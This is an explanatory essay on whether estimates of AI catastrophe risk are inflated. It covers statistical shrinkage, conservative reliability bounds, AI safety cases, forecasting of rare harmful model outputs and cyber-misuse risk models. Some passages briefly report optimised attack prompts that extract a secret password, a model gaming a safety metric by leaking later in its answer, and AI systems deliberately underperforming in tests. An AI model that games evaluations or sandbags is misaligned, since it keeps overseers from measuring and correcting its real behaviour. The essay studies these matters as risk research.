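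Specific arguments about a threat are a good reason to move away from a prior that treats all threats alike, but an analyst should not count them twice. If Ord's reasons for expecting people to lose control of AI produced his estimate of 1 in 10, they cannot also justify a more pessimistic prior for correcting that estimate. They can justify assuming a smaller error in his estimate if other people have tested them. Ord revises his views as evidence about particular threats comes in. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen.

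### Disagreement and error

Titotal based his standard deviation of two orders of magnitude on how much forecasters disagreed, mainly in the 2022 tournament. The highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest. Titotal reports that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within about five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

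A few extreme answers can stretch such ranges. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) compared the 95th and 5th percentiles of the tournament's forecasts to 2100, leaving out forecasts of exactly zero. The 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th for AI and 5,760 times the 5th for nuclear war. If the forecasts were lognormal, their standard deviations would be about 1.7 and 1.1 orders of magnitude. By titotal's rule of thumb, using a standard deviation of 1.7 instead of 2 would reduce his 60,000-fold overestimate to less than a third of that size. The figures still support his view that AI estimates are noisier than nuclear ones.

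Forecasters' disagreement can be larger or smaller than their error. Suppose 100 forecasters disagree with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, but their errors are independent. The geometric mean of their forecasts has an error of only 0.2 orders of magnitude, and the formula lowers it by about a fifth. If they also share an error with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, perhaps because they all read the same book, the formula lowers the mean by a factor of about 250. The spread of their answers would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which correction is right.

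One commenter, dan.pandori, thought the parameters fully explained titotal's result, and that the true risks should vary much more and the errors probably less. Titotal replied with a run that used an exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. He admits that nobody can check the model against real extinction probabilities, but suggests a partial test. A research group could rank events whose probabilities the organisers know, and the organisers could then measure how far the top estimates overshoot.

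### Does the order survive?

If every estimate is equally uncertain and has the same prior, shrinkage lowers the figures without changing their order. As the commenter MaxReith observed, the threat with the highest estimate is then still the best guess for the most dangerous. The order can change if some estimates are more uncertain than others. Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, but titotal suggests he could reasonably rank nuclear war higher if he considered his AI estimate much more uncertain.

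The choice of prior can change which threat ranks higher. For example, we can assume an error of two orders of magnitude in Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI, and of one order in his estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Under the power law with an exponent of 2, the formula gives corrected means of about 1 in 32,000 for AI and 1 in 14,000 for nuclear war, so nuclear war ranks higher. Under the log-uniform prior, the means are 12% and 1.1%, so AI still ranks well above nuclear war.

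## Upper bounds in AI safety tests and risk models

Developers can test an AI system thousands of times before releasing it, whereas researchers can't run experiments to measure how often nuclear wars would cause extinction. But users will put the system in far more situations than the tests covered, so tests that find no failures usually support an upper bound on the risk better than an estimate of it. Some methods for working with such bounds come from engineers who assess software in nuclear reactors and aircraft.

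### From 99% confidence to a 1% risk

Suppose engineers argue that a system fails in fewer than one in a million uses, and they are 99% confident that the argument is right. They have no opinion about how often the system would fail if the argument were wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, look for a chance of failure that the engineers could safely use in a larger safety assessment. Let *y* be the claimed limit (one in a million) and *x* the doubt about it (1%). The worst case follows in three steps:

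1. With probability 1 − *x*, the claim is true. The failure rate is then at most *y*, so the worst case is exactly *y*.
2. With probability *x*, the claim is false. The failure rate could then be anything above *y*, and the worst case is 1, a system that fails every time.
3. The chance of failure on the next use is at most the weighted mean of the two, (1 − *x*)*y* + *x*, which equals *x* + *y* − *xy*.

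For the engineers' system, this gives 0.01 + 0.000001 − 0.00000001, or about 1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt about the claim. Strengthening the claim to one in a billion would leave the result at about 1%, while raising the confidence to 99.9% would reduce it to about 0.1%. The calculation uses the two-term formula for flawed arguments and assumes that disaster is certain if the argument fails.

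The result is a valid upper bound because no distribution that fits the engineers' two numbers has a higher mean. A regulator who can accept a 1% chance of failure therefore needs no further information. But the bound is a poor forecast because it treats every possible flaw in the argument as certain failure. If a flaw would more plausibly mean a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the best estimate is about 1 in 91,000, and the 1% figure is about 900 times too high.

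The formula also leaves out the evidence that made the engineers so confident. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 4,602 uses without a failure support 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. For the same confidence in a rate below 1 in a million, the engineers would need about 4.6 million. If they had run that many tests without a failure and started from a uniform prior, their best estimate would be 1 in 4.6 million, 46,000 times lower than the worst case.

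A system can be certain to fail, and *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) lists complex systems that failed on first use, including the Ariane 5 rocket. But Strigini and Wright reject assuming a worst-case failure rate, because it would predict unacceptably low reliability even for a system that is probably quite reliable.

They also prove that treating the mean failure rate as the known rate always makes long-term survival look less likely than it is. In the worst case above, there is a 1% chance that the system fails every time and a 99% chance that it hardly ever fails. An analyst who treats 1% as the failure rate of each use gets a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 uses. The actual chance is still about 1%, because a system that always fails will fail on the first use, and one that hardly ever fails is very unlikely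 to fail in 100.

Assessors used a rougher version of this reasoning for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. The software that shuts down the reactor was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the plant's other protections found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. According to Bishop and colleagues, part of the argument seems to have been that assessors could treat 1 in 1,000 as the true value because they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000. Under the formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure. With 99% confidence, the worst case is about 1 in 100. Later testing supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence, but nobody had stated how confident the assessors were when they adopted it.

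### What a clean record adds

Conservative Bayesian inference bounds a system's risk using its record of tests without failures. An assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as 99% confidence that the risk is at most one in a million. The method then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the highest risk after the tests. Bishop and colleagues call their bound "very unforgiving" until the system has a long record without failures.

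A single success rules out a system that always fails, so the worst case changes quickly:

| Uses without a failure | Highest chance of failure on the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 100 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 213,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 730,000 |

After 1,000 clean uses, the most damaging possibility is that the claim is false and the system fails about once in 1,000 uses. A higher failure rate would probably have shown up already, and a lower one would do less harm. A system with that failure rate has a 37% chance of a clean record, so the probability that the claim is false falls only from 1% to about 0.37%. The overall risk falls much further because the remaining ways for the claim to be false are less serious. Strigini (2023) likewise said in a workshop talk that after enough safe operation, even a system from the "unlucky 10%" cannot be very bad, and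 the cautious estimate approaches the low risk the developer originally claimed.

Assessors still need a basis for the initial doubt. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly a prior assessment can go wrong. Strigini suggests studying the history of each kind of system and claim to learn how much doubt is appropriate. If an assessor simply chooses 1% or 10%, that choice largely determines the initial risk figure.

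The table assumes that the uses are independent and typical of later use. If the tests resemble one another, software can pass thousands of them and still have a high failure rate, so treating them as independent can make the estimated failure rate far too low. More recent versions of the method also let assessors account for doubt about independence. For AI systems, a clean record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how the system will respond to people trying to misuse it.

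### Seven parts, each needing 99.3%

AI developers have begun to organise their evidence into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an "inability" argument, which holds that a system lacks the skills to cause a given harm. The argument's main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is supported by two others, that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

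Barrett and colleagues applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. They calculated overall confidence in two ways. One multiplies the confidence in each component, and the other adds up the doubts. To reach 95% overall, each component needed about 99.3%:

- product: 0.993⁷ ≈ 95%
- sum of doubts: 7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%

At 95% confidence per component, overall confidence would be only 70% by the first method and 65% by the second. A complete safety case has many more components. With 70 of them, 99.3% confidence in each would give 61% overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such high confidence in claims about uncertain matters, such as what attackers will do.

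These totals measure confidence in the argument, not the safety of the system. Barrett and colleagues compare the argument to a weather forecast. A forecaster who is right 19 times out of 20 when predicting sun can be 95% confident in the forecast, but that figure describes the forecaster's record. Likewise, 70% confidence in a safety case leaves a 30% chance that some part of the argument fails, but the system might still be harmless if it does. Reporting that 30% as the chance of a serious cyberattack tacitly makes the worst-case assumption from the reactor formula.

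The low totals also depend on how the argument is structured. A developer could support one claim with several lines of evidence. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is only a 1% chance that both fail. A developer could also have more confidence in a weaker claim, for example that the probability of damage above a stated amount is no more than 1%.

Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the confidence in each component through a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, exchange reasons and then revise their estimates. Language models serve as the experts. Outsiders can repeat the process and read the reasons, so it is easier to check than a developer's private judgement. But repeating it cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

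### Forecasting failures that tests are too small to find

A developer can also try to estimate the risk from tests in which nothing went wrong. A prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of this the prompt's "elicitation probability". A developer can measure it even if every sampled answer was harmless, because a language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give.

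The method forecasts the most dangerous prompt that users are likely to send:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each test prompt.
2. Take the ten highest and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 test prompts, for instance, counts as roughly a 1-in-1,000 prompt.
3. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Fit a straight line to the scores and the logarithm of the prompts' rarity.
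4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁹ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻²·⁷, or about 1 in 460, for 100,000. The straight line is based on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

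Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 or more. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test prompts' scores instead of a line to the top ten. The next table converts their average errors into factors.

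| Forecast | Typical error, line through top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 20-fold | 320-fold |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 50-fold average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These large errors were in forecasts of very small probabilities. A smaller experiment sampled full answers, which is a more realistic test of whether a user would get useful instructions. The typical error there was only 1.5-fold.

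The line tended to overestimate the risk. It underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve and 50% for an unbiased method. In another experiment, which used the forecasts to decide which of two models should search for harmful prompts, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. The error could be larger for larger deployments, because Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most about a thousandfold and companies may need to extrapolate a millionfold.

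### Why the same method can err in either direction

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found the opposite bias. The study took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models tested.

They attribute the error to three main causes, the first of which pushes forecasts up. The method treats the most dangerous of 1,000 test prompts as a 1-in-1,001 prompt, but its true rarity varies from sample to sample and averages about 1 in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The method therefore overestimates how often prompts that dangerous will turn up. This bias comes from the way the line is fitted, so it affects every model.

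The tail of the scores may also be curved. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than a straight line as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

The most serious cause of low forecasts is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. How well the optimised prompts work can't be inferred from the ordinary ones, so a better way of fitting the line would not help.

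Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the models to make the forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, so the error fell roughly eightfold. A gentler version of the training cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that training might improve a model's scores without making it safer. In the password game, the model could leak the password later in its answer, where it would not affect the score. They checked 8,064 longer answers from one trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training.

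Their training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. They argue that an accidental overestimate is not a reliable safety margin because its size depends on the number of prompts and the shape of the tail. A developer who wants a margin can add one of known size to an accurate forecast.

### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Even an accurate forecast of harmful answers does not show how much damage people will do with them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to estimate that. Most of the team works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. The method has six steps:

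1. Choose scenarios. In their cybersecurity example, combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities, which they narrow down to a few representative ones.
2. Divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each factor without AI, using incident reports, statistics and expert review.
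4. Choose benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, that bear on each factor.
5. Ask experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit distributions to the answers and combine them by simulation.

The experts follow a form of the Delphi process. For each factor they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Probabilities get a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Quantities, such as the number of attackers, get a PERT distribution, which has a lower end, a peak at the best guess, and an upper end. Its mean is:

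(lower end + 4 × best guess + upper end) / 6

In each round of the simulation, the computer picks one expert and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions. This keeps each person's views together, unlike Froolow's simulation of AI takeover, which mixed answers from different people. The rounds together produce a distribution of yearly damage, from which an analyst can take the mean or an upper percentile.

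*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of them. The team used language models to simulate the experts on a larger scale, and a human expert reviewed the models' estimates of the effect of AI. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

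The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. The language models estimated a lower total risk than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues call the models' estimates "more conservative", meaning that the models attributed a smaller effect to AI, whereas a safety engineer would use the same word for a higher estimate of risk.

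### Where caution could enter the model

The method doesn't require worst-case inputs, but experts can introduce them through the ranges they give. Suppose an expert's best guess is that two groups will attempt a certain attack, and the fitted distribution runs from 1 to 20. The mean is (1 + 4 × 2 + 20) / 6, or 4.8. If the expert raises the upper end to 50 to be safe, the mean rises to 9.8, though the best guess is still two. Widening the ranges for attempts per group and damage per attack in the same way as well would multiply the total by about eight, through the same compounded conservatism seen in Superfund.

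Modesty can have a similar effect. If an expert gives the same range with 60% confidence instead of 90%, the resulting distribution is wider. Quantities cannot fall below zero but have no natural upper limit, so the extra width is likely to raise the mean. The higher mean might reflect real uncertainty, and is inflated only if the expert is more confident than she admits. The effect is more limited for probabilities because they cannot exceed 100%.

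Murray and colleagues expect that their model probably underestimates the risk from attacks where a few huge losses make up most of the damage, because their experts describe uncertainty about average values. They recommend modelling such losses separately. They also leave out a standard allowance for attack routes that the model does not contain. If testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately performs badly, the estimates for all the scenarios will be too low.

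In one check, the team gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three. This is good evidence that a specialist will notice clearly implausible numbers. It doesn't show whether the accepted numbers are right, since a reviewer would miss a bias that is common among specialists.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these difficulties. Several of them bear on whether a figure is too high or too low:

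- **Shared causes.** Most models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. As with the steps to AI takeover, ignoring such a link makes the total too low.
- **Missing scenarios.** A model that covers only some kinds of attack may give a lower bound on the total risk, even if every scenario in it is slightly exaggerated.
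- **Changing defences.** Most models describe one attack against a fixed defence, while real defenders and attackers both adapt.
- **No outcomes to check.** Insurers can compare flood models with records of floods. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and records of smaller incidents often omit whether AI played a part.

Correcting for shared causes requires many extra estimates, because any pair of inputs might be correlated. Five inputs form ten pairs, and ten inputs form 45. Each estimated correlation is itself uncertain, so a more detailed model isn't necessarily more accurate. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models instead. If two models give different estimates of total damage but the same precaution reduces it most in both, a decision-maker can choose that precaution.

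They also distinguish setting a safety limit, which may call for cautious assumptions and upper bounds, from choosing between precautions, for which a lower bound or a rough ranking can be enough. A lower bound from a few scenarios cannot show that a system is safe.

### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

Many decisions about AI systems involve no numbers. Several AI companies have frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a system reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Jackson and colleagues note that the definitions of these levels are largely qualitative, using phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons. If a developer cannot show that a system is below the level, it may apply the safeguards anyway.

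OpenAI did this with its model GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026). It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

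The August statement was compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a developer considers leaving a Critical model without safeguards 50 times as bad as applying them to a model that doesn't need them. It should then apply safeguards whenever the probability that the model is Critical exceeds about 2%. Someone who hears only that the developer applied them can't tell whether it put that probability at 3% or 90%. If it was 3%, reading the announcement as "probably Critical" would inflate the estimate considerably.

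Whether a developer can rule out a capability also depends on how many times it tests the model. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can complete a certain attack in at least 10% of attempts. If it fails 20 times in a row, the exact version of the rule of three still gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on its success rate. The developer would need 29 failures in a row to get the bound below 10%, so even a model that could never complete the attack would remain in the "cannot rule out" category after 20 attempts.

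The developer later confirmed the concern about Astra, so anyone who had dismissed the August statement as empty caution would have been wrong. Even if the model had turned out to be below the threshold, the safeguards would have been reasonable as long as the probability had been high enough to justify them. One confirmed case cannot show how often such warnings prove correct. Measuring that would require a record of every model that received a warning, including those later shown to be below the threshold by further tests, preferably with someone other than the developer judging the outcome.

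The September designation also concerns only what the model can do, which is one part of the risk. To predict the damage, an analyst still has to estimate how many attackers will get access to the model, how often they will use it, how many attempts will succeed, and how much damage each success will do. If OpenAI's access restrictions work, fewer attackers will get access, but the model's capability, and therefore its designation, will stay the same.

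## How to check a risk figure for inflation

Someone who reads that AI has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe usually can't tell whether 8% is a best estimate or the product of several upper bounds. If they have the list of inputs, they can find out with a few short calculations. The example here is fictional and deliberately simple.

### An estimate without evidence

Suppose a team wants to know the chance that, within ten years, an AI-assisted attack on power grids will kill at least a million people. It divides the path to this outcome into three steps, each conditional on the earlier ones:

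1. Developers release an AI system that can plan such an attack. The team has no idea how likely this is, so the ceiling is 100%.
2. Someone uses the system to attack. The team is sure only that the chance is below 20%.
3. The grid's defences fail. The team is sure only that the chance is below 40%.

The team also assumes that its uncertainties about the three steps are independent. The total then depends on which value it uses for each step:

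| Value used | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 100% | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Mean of a uniform prior from zero to the ceiling | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Mean of a log-uniform prior over the three factors of ten below the ceiling | 14% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 0.024% |

The highest total is about 330 times the lowest. All three use the same ceilings and no other evidence, so the whole difference comes from the team's assumptions.

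### Removing the evidence and swapping the priors

An analyst can check how much an estimate depends on evidence by removing every test result and incident record, keeping the priors, and recalculating. If the estimate barely changes, it may reflect little more than the priors.

Suppose the team stages 20 mock attacks and the defences hold every time. With the uniform prior, the estimate for step 3 falls from 20% to 4.5%, and the total falls from 1% to 0.23%. With the log-uniform prior, step 3 falls from 5.8% to 1.1%, and the total from 0.024% to 0.0047%. The tests lower both totals four- to fivefold, but the total from the uniform prior is still almost 50 times the other. The gap remains because a record without failures sets no lower limit on the true failure rate, so the estimate still depends on how much weight the prior gives to very low rates.

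If the defences instead fail in 3 of the 20 attacks, the two estimates for step 3 nearly agree, at 18% and 14%. The totals become 0.9% and 0.06%. Most of the remaining gap comes from steps 1 and 2, for which the team still has no evidence.

With the uniform prior, the team learns from these failures even though they barely change the total. The 90% credible interval for step 3 narrows from 2–38% to 7–32%. An analyst should therefore compare the spread of the estimates as well as the totals.

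Swapping the priors is informative only if both are defensible. The log-uniform prior for step 1 implies a two-thirds probability that the chance of a capable system within ten years is below 10%. Someone who follows AI closely may find that far too sceptical. If she uses the uniform prior for step 1 and the log-uniform prior for the other two, her total is 0.084% before any tests.

### Replacing one bound at a time

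Once the team has best estimates, it can replace the ceilings with them one by one and record how much each replacement changes the original 8%. Suppose the best estimates are 80%, 2% and 30%.

| Ceiling replaced | New total | Total divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, 100% by 80% | 6.4% | 1.25 |
| Step 2, 20% by 2% | 0.8% | 10 |
| Step 3, 40% by 30% | 6% | 1.3 |
| All three | 0.48% | 17 |

The original figure was inflated 17-fold, mostly by the ceiling for step 2, so further research should probably start there. The team should record the changes as factors, because the three steps' factors multiply to give the overall factor. If the team used percentage points instead, the three separate reductions would add up to 10.8, more than the original 8%.

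This method works well for a simple product but can fail for other models. Suppose the grid has two weaknesses, attackers will use whichever is easier, and the team has set the chance of success at 40% for each. If the best estimate for both is 4%, replacing only one figure leaves the total unchanged, because attackers would use the other weakness, but replacing both divides the total by ten.

Global sensitivity analysis avoids this problem by varying all the inputs at once over their full ranges. It calculates how much of the variance in the result comes from each input alone and how much comes from combinations. For the three steps, the separate effects of the inputs account for 73% of the variance with uniform priors but only 18% with log-uniform priors. An analyst who changed one input at a time would miss the other 82%, which comes from combinations because the total is high only when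 all three steps are near their ceilings.

Many modellers still use the simpler method. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) calls it the most common approach and notes that it measures sensitivity only around one starting point. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed highly cited papers and found that 41% used global methods and 34% changed one input at a time. The rest had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. In pharmacology and toxicology, only about 10% used global methods.

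One reason researchers rarely use global methods may be that the results are embarrassing. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) quotes Leamer's explanation that "their honesty seems destructive". The paper recommends a single analysis of the whole chain of evidence, with the choice of scenario as one of the inputs. For the power grid, this would mean varying the type of attacker together with the three probabilities, instead of publishing a separate, apparently precise figure for each type.

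### Parts, wholes and other ways of asking

A catastrophe cannot be less likely than one of the ways it could happen. If the team puts the total risk at 1% but elsewhere puts the risk from government attacks at 2%, at least one figure must be wrong.

People easily judge a broad event less likely than a narrower event it includes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that forecasters may give war in the next three years a lower probability than war in one of those years, or war somewhere in the world a lower probability than war in a particular region. Karger and his colleagues consider checks for such inconsistencies especially valuable for events with probabilities close to zero, where there are few outcomes to compare with forecasts.

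The rule can also expose an estimate that is too low. Molly Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand after such an attack. These figures are inconsistent, because the chance of the attack followed by extinction is 1% of one in a thousand, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total.

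Passing the test is weak evidence that a figure is accurate, since 8%, 1% and 0.024% are all consistent with the team's ceilings. A failure is harder to interpret if different people estimated the part and the whole, because they may simply disagree about the risk.

Another check is to ask for the same judgement in a different form. In the 2022 survey, graduates' estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million when the question used odds and gave examples. The team could ask its experts for "1 in X" as well as a percentage, or for the chance that the defences hold as well as the chance that they fail.

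Karger and his colleagues also suggest giving experts a probability and asking for the matching outcome. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance of at least a million deaths, but when asked what death toll has only a 1% chance of being exceeded, she answers 10,000. Her two judgements conflict, because a toll above 10,000 must be more likely than a toll of at least a million. She may have anchored on a number in one of the questions.

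### What a forecaster's record can show

If several figures pass these checks, it is hard to choose between them by comparing the forecasters' records, because rare events seldom happen, even when forecasters ask about many of them. By the rule of three, if each of 300 independent events has a 1% chance, there is still about a 5% chance that none occurs.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 1%, the expected scores are:

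- for a forecast of 1%: 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099
- for a forecast of 0.1%: 0.01 × 0.999² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.00998

A tenfold error worsens the score by only 0.00008 points per question on average. Saying 59% for an event with a true chance of 60% worsens it slightly more. Over the 300 questions, the forecaster who says 0.1% has a 20% chance of getting the better score, which happens if there are no events or only one.

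Results on ordinary questions can easily hide a difference this small. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare outcomes perfectly but has no insight into the others scores 0.125, where lower is better. One who has no insight into the rare events but does modestly better on the 50% questions scores about 0.1, and so looks like the better forecaster.

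Seismologists face this problem with real forecasts. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared a forecast of 0.1% with one a third as high, each applied to 10,000 independent cases. If 0.1% is correct, about ten earthquakes should occur, rather than the three expected under the lower forecast. The Brier score could not distinguish the two forecasts with confidence in 79% of such experiments, nor could the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, in 70%. Serafini and colleagues recommend checking before an experiment whether it will produce enough data to tell the forecasts apart.

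The choice of score also affects which errors are penalized. Under the Brier score, a forecast of zero does better on average than any forecast more than twice the true chance, so calling a 0.1% risk impossible beats putting it at 0.3%. *The problem with the Brier score* warns that this encourages forecasts that are too low. Karger and his colleagues prefer the logarithmic score for existential risks because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and is wrong.

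In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Until a catastrophe happened, a prediction of no change would score equally well whether the risk was high or low.

Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments about events that experts considered 10 to 90% likely, according to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They expect the benefit of superforecasters' methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but say nobody knows how quickly. However, Jeffrey Friedman, who studied the precision of geopolitical forecasts, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that numerical estimates improved accuracy most for very rare events such as mass atrocities. That is a reason to ask for numbers instead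 of words, but it doesn't validate a forecast of extinction.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use such forecasts to justify costly restrictions on AI. They see three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and think none works for extinction through AI:

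- Past cases. Insurers can study accidents among similar drivers, but nothing comparable to extinction through AI has happened.
- Theory. Astronomers can infer the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, because the process is purely physical. No such model exists for technological progress and governance.
- Judgement. A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might point to a good record, but that record comes from very different events.

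They add that a forecaster's track record could not reveal exaggerated tail risks anyway. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. For F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would need to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

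These numbers are so high partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions hides G's small errors. If both answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, because their forecasts differ only below 1%. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of them would concern events below 1%. A tournament devoted to rare events could therefore detect G's habit. It still couldn't show whether G exaggerates the risk of extinction through AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about dissimilar events is stronger than their thought experiment.

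Estimates of AI risk may also be too high because of who makes them. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups worried about existential risk. These are plausible sources of bias, though they don't show how large it is.

Their argument about incentives is weaker. They say that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end because the logarithmic score punishes underestimates heavily. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean, and that they think the median may better match what people intuitively mean by a true belief. For the power grid with log-uniform priors, the mean is 0.024% and the median is 0.00025%, so a forecaster who reports the mean gives a figure almost 100 times the median without exaggerating.

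Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. She also values seeing how estimates change. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. This is a good argument for forecasting in general, but the probabilities in this example were never tiny, and everyone soon learned the outcome.

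Tetlock and colleagues make a stronger case for numbers in a separate debate with critics who prefer precaution to forecasts of extreme events. Governments cannot prepare fully for every threat, so they must set priorities based partly on implicit probabilities. Without some way to dismiss implausible threats, anyone with a frightening story could veto a new technology. A government that declines to restrict AI is likewise implicitly judging that the risk is low enough to accept.

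Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay replied that such policies should also be good if the risk is high. For example, backup equipment for the power grid that pays for itself during ordinary storms would be worth buying whether the chance of an attack is 8% or 0.024%, but it might not be enough at 8%.

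They don't discuss possible underestimates, on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify their figures. That burden of proof is reasonable, but a failure to justify 8% does not make 0.024% the right estimate.

### Checking for figures that are too low

Readers can use the same three steps to look for underestimates. The next table changes one assumption at a time in the original example, where the team had no test results yet.

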